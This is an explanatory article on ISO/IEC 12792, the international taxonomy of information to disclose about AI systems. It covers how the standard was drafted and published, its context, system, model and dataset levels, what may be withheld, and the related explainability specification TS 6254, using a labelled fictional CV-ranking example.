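# ISO/IEC 12792, the international standard on what to disclose about AI systems

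## What the standard is and how it was made

ISO/IEC 12792 is an international standard that classifies the information an organisation can disclose about an AI system. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in November 2025 under the title *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*. It names and defines items such as a system's intended purposes, its functional limitations and the origin of its data, and relates them to the aims of the people who may need them. The items fall into four levels: context, system, model and dataset.

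The standard is a response to the lack of agreed names for the facts that developers, customers, auditors and regulators exchange about AI systems. One supplier's "limitations" can be another's "caveats" or "uses to avoid", and a buyer who compares the two documents has to guess whether the headings mean the same thing. In its introduction to the standard, ISO/IEC (2025) argues that a common terminology helps people from different backgrounds understand each other. Rania Wazir, the project editor, made the same case at a webinar in December 2022. *Event review*, from the British forum AI Standards Hub, reports that Wazir described a common language as a way for stakeholders to work together and as a foundation for later standards that go beyond taxonomy.

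### The committee and the type of document

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental body founded in 1947 and based in Geneva. It draws experts from more than 170 member countries, according to iTeh Standards, a seller of standards. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles artificial intelligence. Within SC 42, Working Group 3 (WG 3), which deals with trustworthiness, drafted ISO/IEC 12792. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, by the group's convenor, David Filip (2024), lists ten documents that the group had already published, on subjects including bias, risk management and functional safety. The experts write the text, and national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany,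 vote on it.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but a contract, procurement rule or law can make one binding on the parties concerned by referring to it. The cover of ISO/IEC's draft (2024) carries a reminder to voters that national regulations may one day refer to the text.

ISO/IEC 12792 is also a taxonomy, which the standard defines as a "systematic classification of items into generic groups". An entry in a taxonomy names an item, explains what it means and indicates why someone might want it, but the organisation decides whether to disclose it. The scope statement mentions no minimum set of disclosures. A list of requirements would instead contain rules that an assessor could check, such as "the supplier shall publish error rates for each group of users". IEEE 7001 is closer to such a list, since it sets measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Within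 SC 42, Filip named the need for standards with verifiable requirements that could be harmonised with regulation as one of the working group's key issues.

### What "transparency" means

ISO/IEC 12792 takes its definition of transparency from an older standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which sets the basic AI terminology for all of SC 42. An AI system is transparent when "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". Under this definition, the information need not be complete or available to the general public. ISO/IEC distinguishes this from organizational transparency, which concerns how an organization communicates its activities and decisions. ISO/IEC 12792 deals mainly with the system, and with the organization only so far as its principles and processes affect the system.

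On 11 January 2023 the AI Standards Hub hosted a workshop in London on the early draft, with 21 participants from companies, government and regulators, civil society and academia. According to the Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, they proposed a different definition of transparency: the availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable" information. In the online discussion that followed, Adam Leon Smith, one of the experts who had led the workshop, changed "faithful" to "truthful" after a commenter argued that "truthful" places a heavier burden on whoever discloses the information. The organisers intended to send the result to Working Group 3.

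None of those adjectives appears in the published definition. A supplier who hands over accurate but unreadable documentation has not achieved transparency under the workshop's wording, but might have under the published wording, depending on how broadly "appropriate" is read. ISO/IEC gives no reason for keeping the older wording. Consistency is a plausible one, because ISO/IEC 12792 relies on ISO/IEC 22989 for its basic terms, and Filip reported trouble coordinating terms, including "transparency", across projects. The definition could still change. In *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the subcommittee told another of its working groups to plan an internal review of ISO/IEC 22989 ahead of ISO's own systematic review in 2027.

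ISO/IEC states three objectives for the standard:

- to improve trustworthiness, accountability and communication among stakeholders, including supply-chain partners, customers, users, society and regulators, through consistent terminology;
- to inform stakeholders about the different elements of transparency, with their relevance and possible limitations for different uses and audiences;
- to serve as a basis for more specific transparency standards, for one technology, industry or region.

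The standard is general largely because of its third objective. While the draft was open for public comment, Ivan Serwano of BSI wrote in *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* that the standard was a starting point for further discussion and development, and was not meant to analyse AI transparency in detail.

### The proposal and the corporate forms behind it

All three objectives go back to the original proposal, which BSI put online for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 12792*. The proposers also suggested that the standard could carry annexes matched to the objectives and expertise of certain stakeholders, and that each annex could include a form with a subset of the taxonomy's items. They named Google's Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes as comparable forms that already existed.

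A Model Card describes a single machine-learning model. The format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell and colleagues. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists its nine sections as model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. In *FactSheets* (2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues modelled IBM's form on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which many industries use to describe a product's lineage and testing. The provider of an AI service fills in its purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance for consumers to read. According to Microsoft, a Transparency Note explains how a product's technology works, which of the system owner's choices influence its behaviour, and why the people and surroundings around it matter.

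The three forms overlap, but one describes a model, one a service, and one a product together with its setting, so a reader cannot line them up section by section. Even within one company, the labels vary. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) still had a Transparency Note for the version of its Copilot assistant that individuals use, but it called the corresponding document for organisations an "Application card".

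### From project to publication

The ISO project began on 15 February 2022, according to DIN. Filip reported a three-year plan, with publication due on 14 February 2025. Rania Wazir of Austria edited the text, and SC 42's resolutions of October 2024 re-appointed her as project editor.

According to DIN's record, a parallel European project began on 23 August 2023 under JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It was set up under the Vienna Agreement, which allows ISO and CEN to develop one text together and put it to both memberships at once. Filip reported that the drafters had to leave ISO's online drafting tool because it did not support parallel ballots with CEN. Administrative problems with the committee draft, an earlier version for comment within SC 42, had already delayed the work by about two months.

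ISO/IEC registered the draft international standard (DIS) on 15 February 2024, and national bodies voted on it from 23 April to 16 July. The working group then went through their comments. In October 2024, Filip expected that work to finish that week at the SC 42 meeting in Versailles, but ISO/IEC's final draft (2025) is dated 19 May 2025. The vote on the final draft (FDIS) ran from 2 June to 28 July 2025, and the text moved to the publication stage the next day. CEN approved it on 29 August. ISO/IEC published the standard on 11 November 2025, about nine months after the original target, and the European edition followed a week later without modification.

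Both ballots evidently succeeded, since the text advanced after each, but the size of the majorities is harder to establish. Filip's report gives the count for a related document on bias (28 in favour, 1 against, 11 abstentions) but not for ISO/IEC 12792.

CEN and CENELEC rules require the standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt the European edition as a national standard, and to withdraw conflicting standards, by May 2026. Estonia's edition took effect on 1 December 2025, according to EVS, the Estonian standards body. The standard remains voluntary after adoption, and would need a separate step to have any legal effect under the EU AI Act. Outside those 34 countries, Albania's standards body, DPS (2026), published its edition on 20 May 2026, and Oman approved one on 15 June 2026, according to the catalogue of the Gulf standards organisation, GSO (2026).

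### What changed between the draft and the final text

The tables of contents of the 2024 draft and the published standard are nearly identical for the system and model levels and differ mainly in other parts.

| Part | Draft, 2024 | Published standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 5, overview | No separate clause on constraints | New clause 5.3, "Constraints on transparency disclosures" |
| Clause 6, stakeholders | General remarks and stakeholder roles | New clause 6.2, "Transparency objectives and goals" |
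| Clause 7.3, environmental context | No subdivisions | Separate headings for particular environmental disclosures and organizational disclosures |
| Clause 10.5, dataset domain and purposes | No subdivisions | Separate headings for language data and vision data |
| Annex A | Examples of AI system transparency | Examples of transparency templates |
| Annex B | Information disclosures for language data | Examples of stakeholder roles in transparency |

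The drafters removed the annex on language data, but clause 10.5 now has a heading on that subject, which suggests that they moved at least some of the material into the main text and added a counterpart for images. The new Annex A is the closest equivalent to the forms in the original proposal. It is one page long, which is enough for pointers to templates or a very short sample, but hardly enough for a full form for each audience.

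Smaller edits seem meant to tidy the text. The published scope no longer mentions a "horizontal approach", the list of definitions adds "data breach", and the foreword now credits the collaboration with CEN. The introduction also now explains concept drift and data drift, two ways a system's performance can change as the world or the system's input data change.

The drafters added all the new clauses between sending the 2024 version out to vote and issuing the final draft in May 2025, so the national bodies' comments are a likely source. ISO/IEC's marked-up comparison (2025) of the two drafts shows edits to the front matter but gives no reasons for them.

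### Price and free access

ISO sells the 45-page standard for 181 Swiss francs, and DIN (2025) sells it in Germany from 207.20 euros. Free previews cover the complete table of contents, the foreword and introduction, the scope, the 16 definitions, and the overview in clause 5 as far as the opening of clause 5.4. The detailed entries in clauses 6 to 10, which make up most of the document, are only in the paid text. For example, the previews list entries for "Computational costs" and "Data provenance", but readers have to buy the standard to learn what ISO/IEC recommends that an organisation record under them.

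## The four levels of information and how they fit together

Clauses 7 to 10 of the standard divide information about an AI system into four levels: the context in which the system operates, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets behind the models. The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) has 50 lowest-level headings under these clauses, excluding those titled "General": four on context, 22 on the system, 15 on models and nine on datasets. The right-hand column below paraphrases ISO/IEC's groups as questions, mostly from the headings alone.

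| Level | Group of elements | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Society | Whom does the system affect, including workers and consumers? |
| Context | Environment | What does the system cost in energy, water and emissions? |
| System | Basic information | What is the system, and who supplies it? |
| System | Organizational processes | How does the supplier govern its work and manage risk and quality? |
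| System | Applicability | What is the system for, and what should nobody use it for? |
| System | Technical characteristics | What goes in and out, and how do the parts connect? |
| System | Access to internal elements | Which inner parts, such as source code, can an outsider inspect? |
| System | Quality and performance | How did the supplier test the system, and how well does it work? |
| Model | Basic information | Which model is this? |
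| Model | Usage and interplay | What does the model do in the system, and which other models does it need? |
| Model | Technical characteristics | How does the model work, and how did its developer build it? |
| Model | Data used | Which data went into the model? |
| Model | Functional correctness | How often is the model's output right? |
| Dataset | Basic information | Which dataset is this? |
| Dataset | Provenance | Where did the data come from, and who paid for them? |
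| Dataset | Properties | What do the data consist of? |
| Dataset | Domain and purposes | What subject do the data cover, and what are they good for? |
| Dataset | Biases and limitations | Whom or what do the data leave out or distort? |
| Dataset | Societal considerations | Whom could the data affect? |
| Dataset | Preparation | How did people clean and label the data? |
| Dataset | Maintenance | Who corrects and updates the data? |

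The number of headings does not reliably indicate the amount of detail. The context level has four headings and the system level has 22, but they take up roughly the same space, about eight pages each. Seven of the model-level entries share a single page, so each can hardly be more than a definition and a remark, while data provenance takes up about two pages.

### Context: people and the environment

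ISO/IEC gives the transparency needs of "labour stakeholders" as an example of the context level, so the entry on labour practices could cover people who work with an AI system or whose jobs depend on its output. It may also cover people who label training data, although ISO/IEC discusses their pay at the dataset level. Consumer needs have a separate heading, which is better suited to someone choosing a product than to someone whose employer has installed it.

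For the environment, the standard defines three measures: carbon footprint, water footprint and power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE describes a data centre. It is the ratio of the energy that the whole site consumes to the energy that its information technology (IT) equipment consumes:

PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of the IT equipment

Suppose a data centre uses 12 gigawatt-hours in a year, 10 for its servers, storage and network equipment and 2 for cooling, lighting and similar overheads. Its PUE is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. A site with no overheads would have a PUE of 1.

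The definition in ISO/IEC 12792, borrowed from a separate standard on PUE, requires only that both figures cover the same period. The current edition of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Power usage effectiveness (PUE)* (2026), is stricter. It specifies a continuous period of 12 months and calls figures for other periods "interim PUE". A site needs less cooling in a cold month, so a figure for that month alone can make the site look better than it is over a year. The PUE standard sets no target value.

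PUE also does not measure how much computing a model needs. If training a model takes 500 megawatt-hours at the servers of this data centre, the whole site uses about 500 × 1.2 = 600 megawatt-hours. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that causes 240 tonnes of emissions. A second model that needs twice the computing would cause 480 tonnes at the same PUE.

Even the 240 tonnes are only part of a carbon footprint as ISO/IEC defines it. The definition covers greenhouse gas emissions minus removals across a product's life cycle, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, so making the chips and running the finished model would also count. Two suppliers could publish "carbon footprints" that cover very different things, but if they state what they included, readers can use the shared definition to see the difference.

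### System: purposes, live data and performance

The distinction between system and model comes from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, for objectives people have set. A model is a mathematical or other logical representation of something, such as a process or a body of data. In a spam filter, the model estimates how likely a message is to be spam. The system also includes the software that moves the message to another folder and the screen where a user can move it back.

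The five entries under "Applicability" are intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended uses and precluded uses. Functional limitations cover what the system does badly or cannot do, while precluded uses are those the supplier rules out. A face-recognition system might identify people in a crowd very accurately, but its supplier might still preclude that use for legal or ethical reasons. The EU AI Act has similar wording. According to the online collection *AI Act Documents*, instructions should educate deployers, the Act's term for professional users, about "the intended and precluded uses".

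ISO/IEC defines "production data" as data that a system acquires in operation and for which it calculates an output. The term does not refer to manufacturing or to how a developer produced a dataset. For a spam filter, production data are the incoming messages, and training data are the older messages from which the developer built the model. Production data belong to the system level because they depend on where and how someone uses the system, so two customers with the same model can have entirely different production data.

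The group on quality and performance includes "Runtime measurements", "Verification and validation processes" and a comparison with alternative systems. Runtime is the period when a program is running, so the first heading suggests measurements from actual operation rather than from tests before release. Response times and error rates in live use are likely examples.

In the 2024 draft, ISO/IEC described the system level as documenting how the system "interacts with its environment". That description fitted an entry on programming interfaces but not entries on the supplier's governance or access to source code. The published text simply refers to disclosures at the AI system level.

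### Models and datasets

The model level is the most technical. It has entries for the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, the hardware and computation required, and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. There is also an entry for the features, or measurable properties, that the model extracts from its input, such as the number of links in an email.

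One model-level entry deals with "evolutive systems", which ISO/IEC defines as AI systems whose behaviour can change "without an explicit action" from their developer. Its examples are systems with a storage component, systems that use users' actions and feedback, and systems that continue to learn in operation. A chatbot that stores notes about past conversations can count as evolutive even if its model never changes, because the notes alter its later answers. ISO/IEC adds that a system's behaviour can change while its goal stays the same, which can make the system better or worse at reaching that goal. Test results from before release may therefore no longer hold.

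Datasets have their own level because several AI systems can reuse the same dataset for different purposes. If the facts about a dataset appeared only in one system's documentation, developers of the other systems would have to find them there or write them again. Some dataset entries are specific to one kind of data. For example, language variety matters for recorded speech but not for most collections of photographs.

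*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach in its documentation templates for the AI Act. Its data template is designed so that a dataset's owner can complete it without knowing every later use. In one example, a developer who wants to estimate skin health takes a collection of face photographs labelled by gender and adds labels for skin tone, oiliness and face shape. The developer can work with the owner on a new version of the dataset, or publish a separate dataset whose documentation refers to the original. In both cases, the new documentation mainly covers what the developer added.

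### The modular rule

ISO/IEC designed the taxonomy to be modular, so the documentation of one AI system can also refer to all or part of another's. Its example is a general-purpose model, one suited to many different tasks, that a developer releases as open source.

The developer documents the model at the model level. ISO/IEC suggests that it can also be useful to complete the system level, even though the model is not yet part of any particular product, because that is where recommended and precluded uses belong. Another organisation then builds the model into a more complex system and writes new documentation, in which it

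- describes its own system at the system level, including the uses it recommends or precludes;
- refers to the developer's documentation for the model-level facts about the general-purpose model;
- adds a model-level section for any custom model that it developed itself;
- leaves out the developer's system-level information where it considers that information irrelevant.

The last step keeps a product's documentation from filling up with advice about unrelated uses. It also gives considerable discretion to the organisation that builds the product, which may prefer to omit an awkward warning. However, ISO/IEC's example of irrelevant information covers only uses of the general-purpose model that differ from the new system's use, so a warning about the use the organisation has chosen would not fit that example.

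ISO/IEC's case also leaves out models that fall between those an organisation adopts unchanged and those it develops itself. Many firms fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on their own examples. The original documentation then no longer describes the model accurately, but a wholly new section would repeat much of it. Lucaj and colleagues propose giving the fine-tuned model its own document, which refers to the original for whatever has stayed the same.

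### An invented example: screening CVs

This example is the author's own, and its products and figures are fictional. A software firm sells Sorrel, a tool that ranks job applications. Sorrel uses Quern, a language model that another company released with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Quern extracts the applicant's work history and skills from each CV. A smaller scoring model, which the firm trained itself, then ranks the applicants.

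| Level | Element | Entry in Sorrel's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices | Sorrel takes over the first reading of CVs; recruiters can overrule any ranking |
| Context | Particular environmental disclosures | 0.5 watt-hours per CV at the servers, or 0.6 with the data centre's PUE of 1.2 |
| System | Intended purposes | Ranking applications for office jobs against a job description, for a recruiter to review |
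| System | Functional limitations | Unreliable on scanned CVs; no tests outside English and German |
| System | Precluded uses | Rejecting applicants without human review; estimating age, health or ethnic origin |
| System | Production data | CVs and job descriptions that employers upload |
| System | System decomposition | Quern extracts the facts; the scoring model ranks the applicants |
| System | Runtime measurements | Recruiters overruled 9% of rankings last month |
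| Model | All model-level elements for Quern | Reference to Quern's documentation, version 2.1 |
| Model | Functional correctness of the scoring model | Agreement with recruiters on 80% of 2,000 test CVs, using facts that staff extracted by hand |
| Dataset | Data provenance | 40,000 past applications to twelve employers, with recruiters' ratings |
| Dataset | Data biases and limitations | Few applicants over 55; the ratings may reflect recruiters' prejudices |

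Quern's developer recommends the model for translation and programming and rules it out for medical diagnosis, but the firm can leave this out. If the developer also warns that Quern often misreads CVs with long career breaks, the firm needs to keep that warning, preferably among Sorrel's own functional limitations, where an employer will look for it. If the firm later builds a tool for comparing salaries from the same 40,000 applications, it can refer to the existing dataset section unchanged.

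The example also shows why documenting the parts well is not enough to document the whole. Suppose Quern extracts the right facts from 95% of all CVs, but from only 85% of those with long career breaks. Suppose too that the scoring model is right for 80% of correctly extracted CVs in both groups, and that any extraction error makes the ranking wrong. Sorrel then gets 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of all CVs right, but 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of those with career breaks. Neither model's documentation contains the 76% or the 68% figure. The firm has to test the complete tool to find out whether the gap is real, because these estimates could be too low or too high.

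Lucaj and colleagues make this point about ALiSNet, a model that an online retailer used to trace customers' silhouettes in photographs and help recommend clothing sizes. The model worked well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its accuracy differed detectably between body shapes. Even for the shapes with the worst results, the average error was smaller than that of a trained person taking measurements. Lucaj and colleagues still advise developers to test the complete system, because small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next.

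### Missing documents, new versions and agents

The modular rule depends on the original developer's documentation being good enough to refer to. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that the quality of documentation varies considerably between providers. It also cites a notable decline in average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford University's regular assessment of the companies that develop such models. *MÖVE* argues that inadequate documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model.

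Some of the missing information can be recovered. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that gathers documentation from scattered public sources, without the developers' cooperation, and uses several language models to judge how complete it is. The firm behind Sorrel could also measure Quern's accuracy on its own CVs. But it could not learn from testing where Quern's training data came from or how the developer prepared them. The overview of the taxonomy gives no instruction for this situation. The most useful entry would probably state that the developer has not published the information, so that readers do not assume the element does not apply.

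A document can also change after someone has referred to it. Lucaj and colleagues recommend treating each version of a document as fixed, so that people can reconstruct what was true of the system at a given time. ISO/IEC 12792 defines a tool that could help, the digital fingerprint, which is a sequence of bits that an algorithm calculates from a document. Any change to the document produces a different fingerprint, so a firm that records the fingerprint of the version it relied on can later check whether the text is the same.

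Fixed versions work best when the firm also controls the model. Sorrel's maker runs its own copy of Quern, which stays the same until the firm replaces it, although Quern's developer may discover new limitations in the meantime. A firm that uses a model through another company's online service has less control, because the provider may update the model while the reference still points to the old description. The templates of Lucaj and colleagues let developers who use a model add themselves to a "Known Usages" section in its documentation. This list would also help the model's developer warn them of changes.

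Keeping all these references current takes work. When Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people about their documentation templates, eight raised the problem of duplicated information across linked documents, which could make upkeep unsustainable. Seven feared that the templates' breadth would overwhelm people who work on one task. In response, Lucaj and colleagues colour-coded the parts of the application template that come from data and model documents, and made it possible to automate the documentation. The interviews concerned different documents and mostly involved technical staff, but a taxonomy with 50 entries and references between its levels is open to the same complaints.

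AI agents are harder to fit into the four levels. ISO/IEC defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and takes actions to achieve its goals. A recruiting agent might use one model to plan its work and another to read CVs, then search the web, write to applicants and enter interviews in a calendar. The taxonomy covers much of this. "System decomposition" can list the parts, "Dependence on other models" can describe how the models rely on each other, and the entry on evolutive systems applies if the agent keeps a memory. The drafters also gave the topic slightly more prominence before publication by renaming the model-level group "Usage" as "Usage and model interplay".

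The tools are harder to place. A calendar or search engine may be neither a model nor a dataset, and no heading is devoted to the actions a system can take or the permissions it holds. An organisation could describe them under "Expected inputs and outputs" or "Application programming interface", but two organisations might choose differently, and a customer comparing their agents would again have to guess which headings correspond. If an agent selects its tools and models afresh for each task, a list of its parts also does not show which combination handled a particular applicant. The customer would need the agent's logs to find out, which would make the taxonomy's entry on "Logging and storing" one of the most important in the document.

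## Who needs which information, what can be withheld, and where explanations come in

An auditor can learn a lot from a recruiting agent's logs, but most rejected applicants couldn't understand them. According to ISO/IEC, Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 12792 discusses how the need for transparency varies with the people involved and the context of the AI system. One subclause covers transparency objectives and goals, and a longer one covers selected stakeholder roles. Annex B gives two pages of examples of these roles and is "informative", ISO's term for material that contains no requirements.

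The introduction to the standard mentions two roles, although the headings do not name them. A customer needs information to determine whether a system suits their situation, and an auditor needs it to assess whether the system meets the applicable requirements. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), known as TS 6254, has a fuller list that covers users, developers, evaluators, auditors, regulators, several kinds of supplier, and "AI subjects", the people whom a system affects. ISO/IEC cautions that the list is not comprehensive and that the roles overlap. For example, a firm that builds a hiring tool and uses it to recruit its own staff is both developer and user.

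*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents from 2019 to 2024, including the AI Act and the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. All seven call for information that suits its audience, but many are vague about who the audiences are. Only four explicitly mention testing or auditing organisations. ISO/IEC 22989 is the only one that does not explicitly mention affected non-users, such as job candidates whose applications an AI system rates. ISO/IEC 12792 covers a wider audience, counting society among the stakeholders and including entries for workers and consumers.

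### One error rate and four readers

Sorrel, the fictional CV-ranking tool from the previous section, shows how much these needs can differ. Suppose its maker has now tested the complete tool and confirmed the earlier estimates that it ranks 24% of all CVs wrongly, and 32% of those with long career breaks.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs to know about the 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to repair | Which component causes the errors |
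| Employer | Whether and how to use Sorrel | How many applicants the errors affect, whether they push people up or down, and what recruiters can do |
| Applicant | Whether to challenge a ranking | That a tool ranked the CV, that it often misreads career breaks, and how to ask for a human check |
| Auditor | Whether Sorrel meets a stated requirement | The size of the test, the definition of "wrong", the versions of both models, and the requirement itself |

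The developer needs the most technical detail. The gap in error rates comes from Quern, the language model that extracts facts from the CVs, because the scoring model is equally accurate for both groups. If the developer cuts Quern's error rate for CVs with career breaks from 15% to 5%, the overall error rate for these applicants falls from 32% to 24%, and the gap disappears. Raising the scoring model's accuracy from 80% to 90% would help everyone but widen the gap from 8 to 9 percentage points.

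An employer with 200 applications, 25 of them from people with long career breaks, can expect about eight wrong rankings in that group, so it may have recruiters read those 25 CVs. The percentage is much less useful to an applicant, because it does not show whether Sorrel ranked their own CV wrongly.

The auditor has to check whether the gap is real. If the test included 100 CVs with career breaks and Sorrel got 32 wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 41%. That range includes the 24% for all CVs, so the difference could be chance. With 1,000 such CVs and the same error rate, the interval would be about 29% to 35%, which excludes 24%. The auditor also needs a requirement to check the result against, such as a contract that limits the gap to five percentage points. ISO/IEC 12792 defines "specified requirement" and "attestation" (a statement that a product has been shown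 to meet such requirements), but setting the limit is outside its scope.

### What an organisation can leave out

Clause 5.3 covers the reasons for leaving an element out. ISO/IEC considers every element useful in at least some cases but does not expect each one to apply to every system.

Sometimes there is nothing to disclose. The maker of an entirely new type of system has no alternative to compare it with, and a dataset that volunteers created may have had no funder. ISO/IEC adds that diversity considerations can be inappropriate for a dataset meant to represent one group, such as elderly women with a speech disorder.

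In other cases, the organisation has the information but also has a reason to withhold it. ISO/IEC gives three examples: source code that includes proprietary code, a funder whose name a contract protects, and the pay of data labellers, which can be private. For each element, an organisation can also consider whether disclosure would do individuals or society more harm than good, and whether it would break a law or contract. For example, if Sorrel's maker published the exact phrases that raise a ranking, applicants could paste them into their CVs, and the rankings would become less meaningful for everyone.

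These reasons reflect that transparency is one of several characteristics of trustworthiness, a relationship that clause 5 sets out to describe. ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and lists security and privacy as characteristics alongside transparency. Disclosing more can help people verify a system, but it can also compromise security or privacy.

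An organisation that cannot disclose everything to everyone can often disclose part of the information, or share it with fewer people. Sorrel's maker may have promised not to name the twelve employers who supplied its training data, but it could still state their industries and countries. It could publish the average pay of its labellers without revealing any individual's pay. It could show its source code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Clause 5.3 does not discuss these options, although they would resolve many of the conflicts it describes.

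### The dispute over discretion

One objection is that the organisation with something to hide also decides what to reveal. Clause 5.3 sets no minimum, gives no method for weighing costs against benefits, and includes no instruction to record the reasons for a decision. Sorrel's maker could conclude that publishing the 32% would cost it more in lost sales than it would gain in trust. ISO/IEC mentions only harms to individuals and societies, but the word "costs" is broad enough to include a supplier's lost revenue as well.

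*Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) raised a similar concern about policies in the EU, the US and the UK. It found that these policies appeared to let providers decide how explainable their systems should be, and warned that an uninterested provider might choose the easiest solution. The paper predates clause 5.3 and is about explanations, but providers have the same incentive under the clause. A provider could also draw attention to the parts of its data and design that look good while telling affected people nothing they could act on. The paper acknowledged competing interests, including trade secrets and the privacy of third parties. Adam Leon Smith, one of its three authors, also helped develop both ISO/IEC documents.

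The main reply is that a classification covering every sector cannot set a sensible minimum. Requirements strict enough to help job applicants assessed by a hiring tool would burden the maker of a spam filter. ISO/IEC 12792 therefore leaves minimums to laws, contracts and narrower standards, for which it is meant to be a basis. This reading fits Serwano's description of it as a starting point. The European Commission prefers to rely on international standards, but says new standards will provide guidance where the international ones do not align with the AI Act.

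In the meantime, an employer can set its own minimum in its contract with Sorrel's maker. The contract could require entries under "Functional correctness" and "Data biases and limitations", with a separate error rate for each group of applicants and the number of CVs used to calculate each rate.

This reply answers the complaint about the lack of a minimum, but it does not explain why the clause doesn't require organisations to record what they omit. An organisation in any sector could mark each missing element as inapplicable, unknown or withheld. This would take a spam filter's maker very little effort and would show an employer which gaps to ask about.

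### TS 6254 and the meaning of "explainability"

Even if a supplier discloses everything in the taxonomy, an applicant may not know why Sorrel ranked them low. TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025, addresses that kind of question. It comes from the same working group as ISO/IEC 12792, but a technical specification needs less agreement than a full international standard. TS 6254 describes methods for making the behaviour of AI systems understandable, with guidance on when to use them. It also aims to help people comply with regulations that use different words for the same thing.

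ISO/IEC notes that people discuss these methods as explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. BSI, for example, confused the terms when it announced the specification as "Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent", since the specification explicitly excludes transparency from its concept of explainability.

ISO/IEC defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Some circles use "interpretability" for the same concept, according to the specification, which neither defines that word separately nor distinguishes between the two. It does define *intrinsic* interpretability, which a model has if its structure or content holds the decision process in an intelligible form. A short list of rules can qualify, but a structure with millions of parameters usually does not, even if people have full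 access to it.

At the AI Standards Hub's workshop in January 2023, participants proposed one definition of explainability for algorithms and another for policy. The policy definition would have included documentation of the development process and statements of a system's limitations, both of which now fall under transparency. Many other documents define transparency more broadly than ISO/IEC does. In six of the seven that Genovesi and colleagues compared, it includes explaining a system's outputs. A supplier that reads "transparency" in a law or contract therefore cannot assume that ISO/IEC's narrower meaning applies.

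The two ISO/IEC documents define transparency slightly differently. In ISO/IEC 12792, appropriate information is "made available" to stakeholders, whereas in TS 6254 it is "communicated" to them. For example, a supplier that posts its documentation on a hard-to-find page of its website has made it available but hardly communicated it.

### From a person's objective to a method

TS 6254 starts from what people want to do with an explanation. An explanation of a system's inner workings is useful to a developer, who can change the system. A loan applicant, who can't, may get more from an explanation that concentrates on things they understand and control. A doctor may want to know whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis. Nannini and colleagues similarly say that people subject to a decision may need an explanation to contest it, developers to find faults, and auditors to judge whether a model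 is ready for use.

The specification then classifies explanations by properties such as completeness, depth and the audience's expertise, and by form, including numbers, images, text and examples. It sorts explanation methods into four main technical approaches. The examples for Sorrel below are the author's own.

| Approach | How it works | Example for Sorrel |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Study the system's results on selected cases | Compare errors on CVs with and without career breaks |
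| Post hoc interpretation | Analyse a model after its developer has built it | Estimate how much each fact on a CV changed its ranking |
| Inherently interpretable components | Build parts that people can follow directly | Use a scorecard with fixed points for each skill |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Design the process so that it yields useful information along the way | Show recruiters the facts that Quern extracted before the ranking |

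Post hoc methods can be local, explaining a single result, or global, describing how the model generally reaches its results. An applicant usually wants a local explanation, while an employer choosing a tool may prefer a global one.

The first row also shows that disclosure and explanation can overlap. Sorrel's documentation can present a comparison of error rates as a fact about its performance, but ISO/IEC also uses "Error analysis" as a heading for explanation methods. A customer can use the figures to learn how well the tool performs, and a developer can use them to find out why it fails.

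### A disclosure and an explanation side by side

Sorrel's documentation states that the firm trained the scoring model on 40,000 past applications to twelve employers, with recruiters' ratings. This is a disclosure, and it is the same for every reader. An explanation covers one result. For example, if Sorrel ranks an applicant 140th out of 200, the recruiter's screen might show that this is mainly because the tool counted two years of relevant experience, while the job description asked for five.

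The applicant's CV lists six years of experience, but Quern missed the four that came before a career break. The explanation lets the applicant or recruiter spot the mistake, which the description of the training data could not do. But the explanation does not show where the scoring model's heavy weighting of experience came from, or that the recruiters' ratings may reflect prejudice. The training data might be the real problem even if every explanation were accurate.

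Quern is an even clearer case of disclosure without explanation. Its weights, the numbers that determine its output, are public, but reading them would not show a recruiter why it missed four years of work. A supplier could also do the reverse, keeping its data, code and models secret while giving each applicant an accurate list of the facts that lowered their ranking.

Access to the system can still determine which explanations are possible. ISO/IEC calls a system a "closed box" if people can obtain only its outputs. An employer with only that access to Sorrel could alter a CV and see whether its ranking changes, but could not use a method that needs the scoring model's internal calculations.

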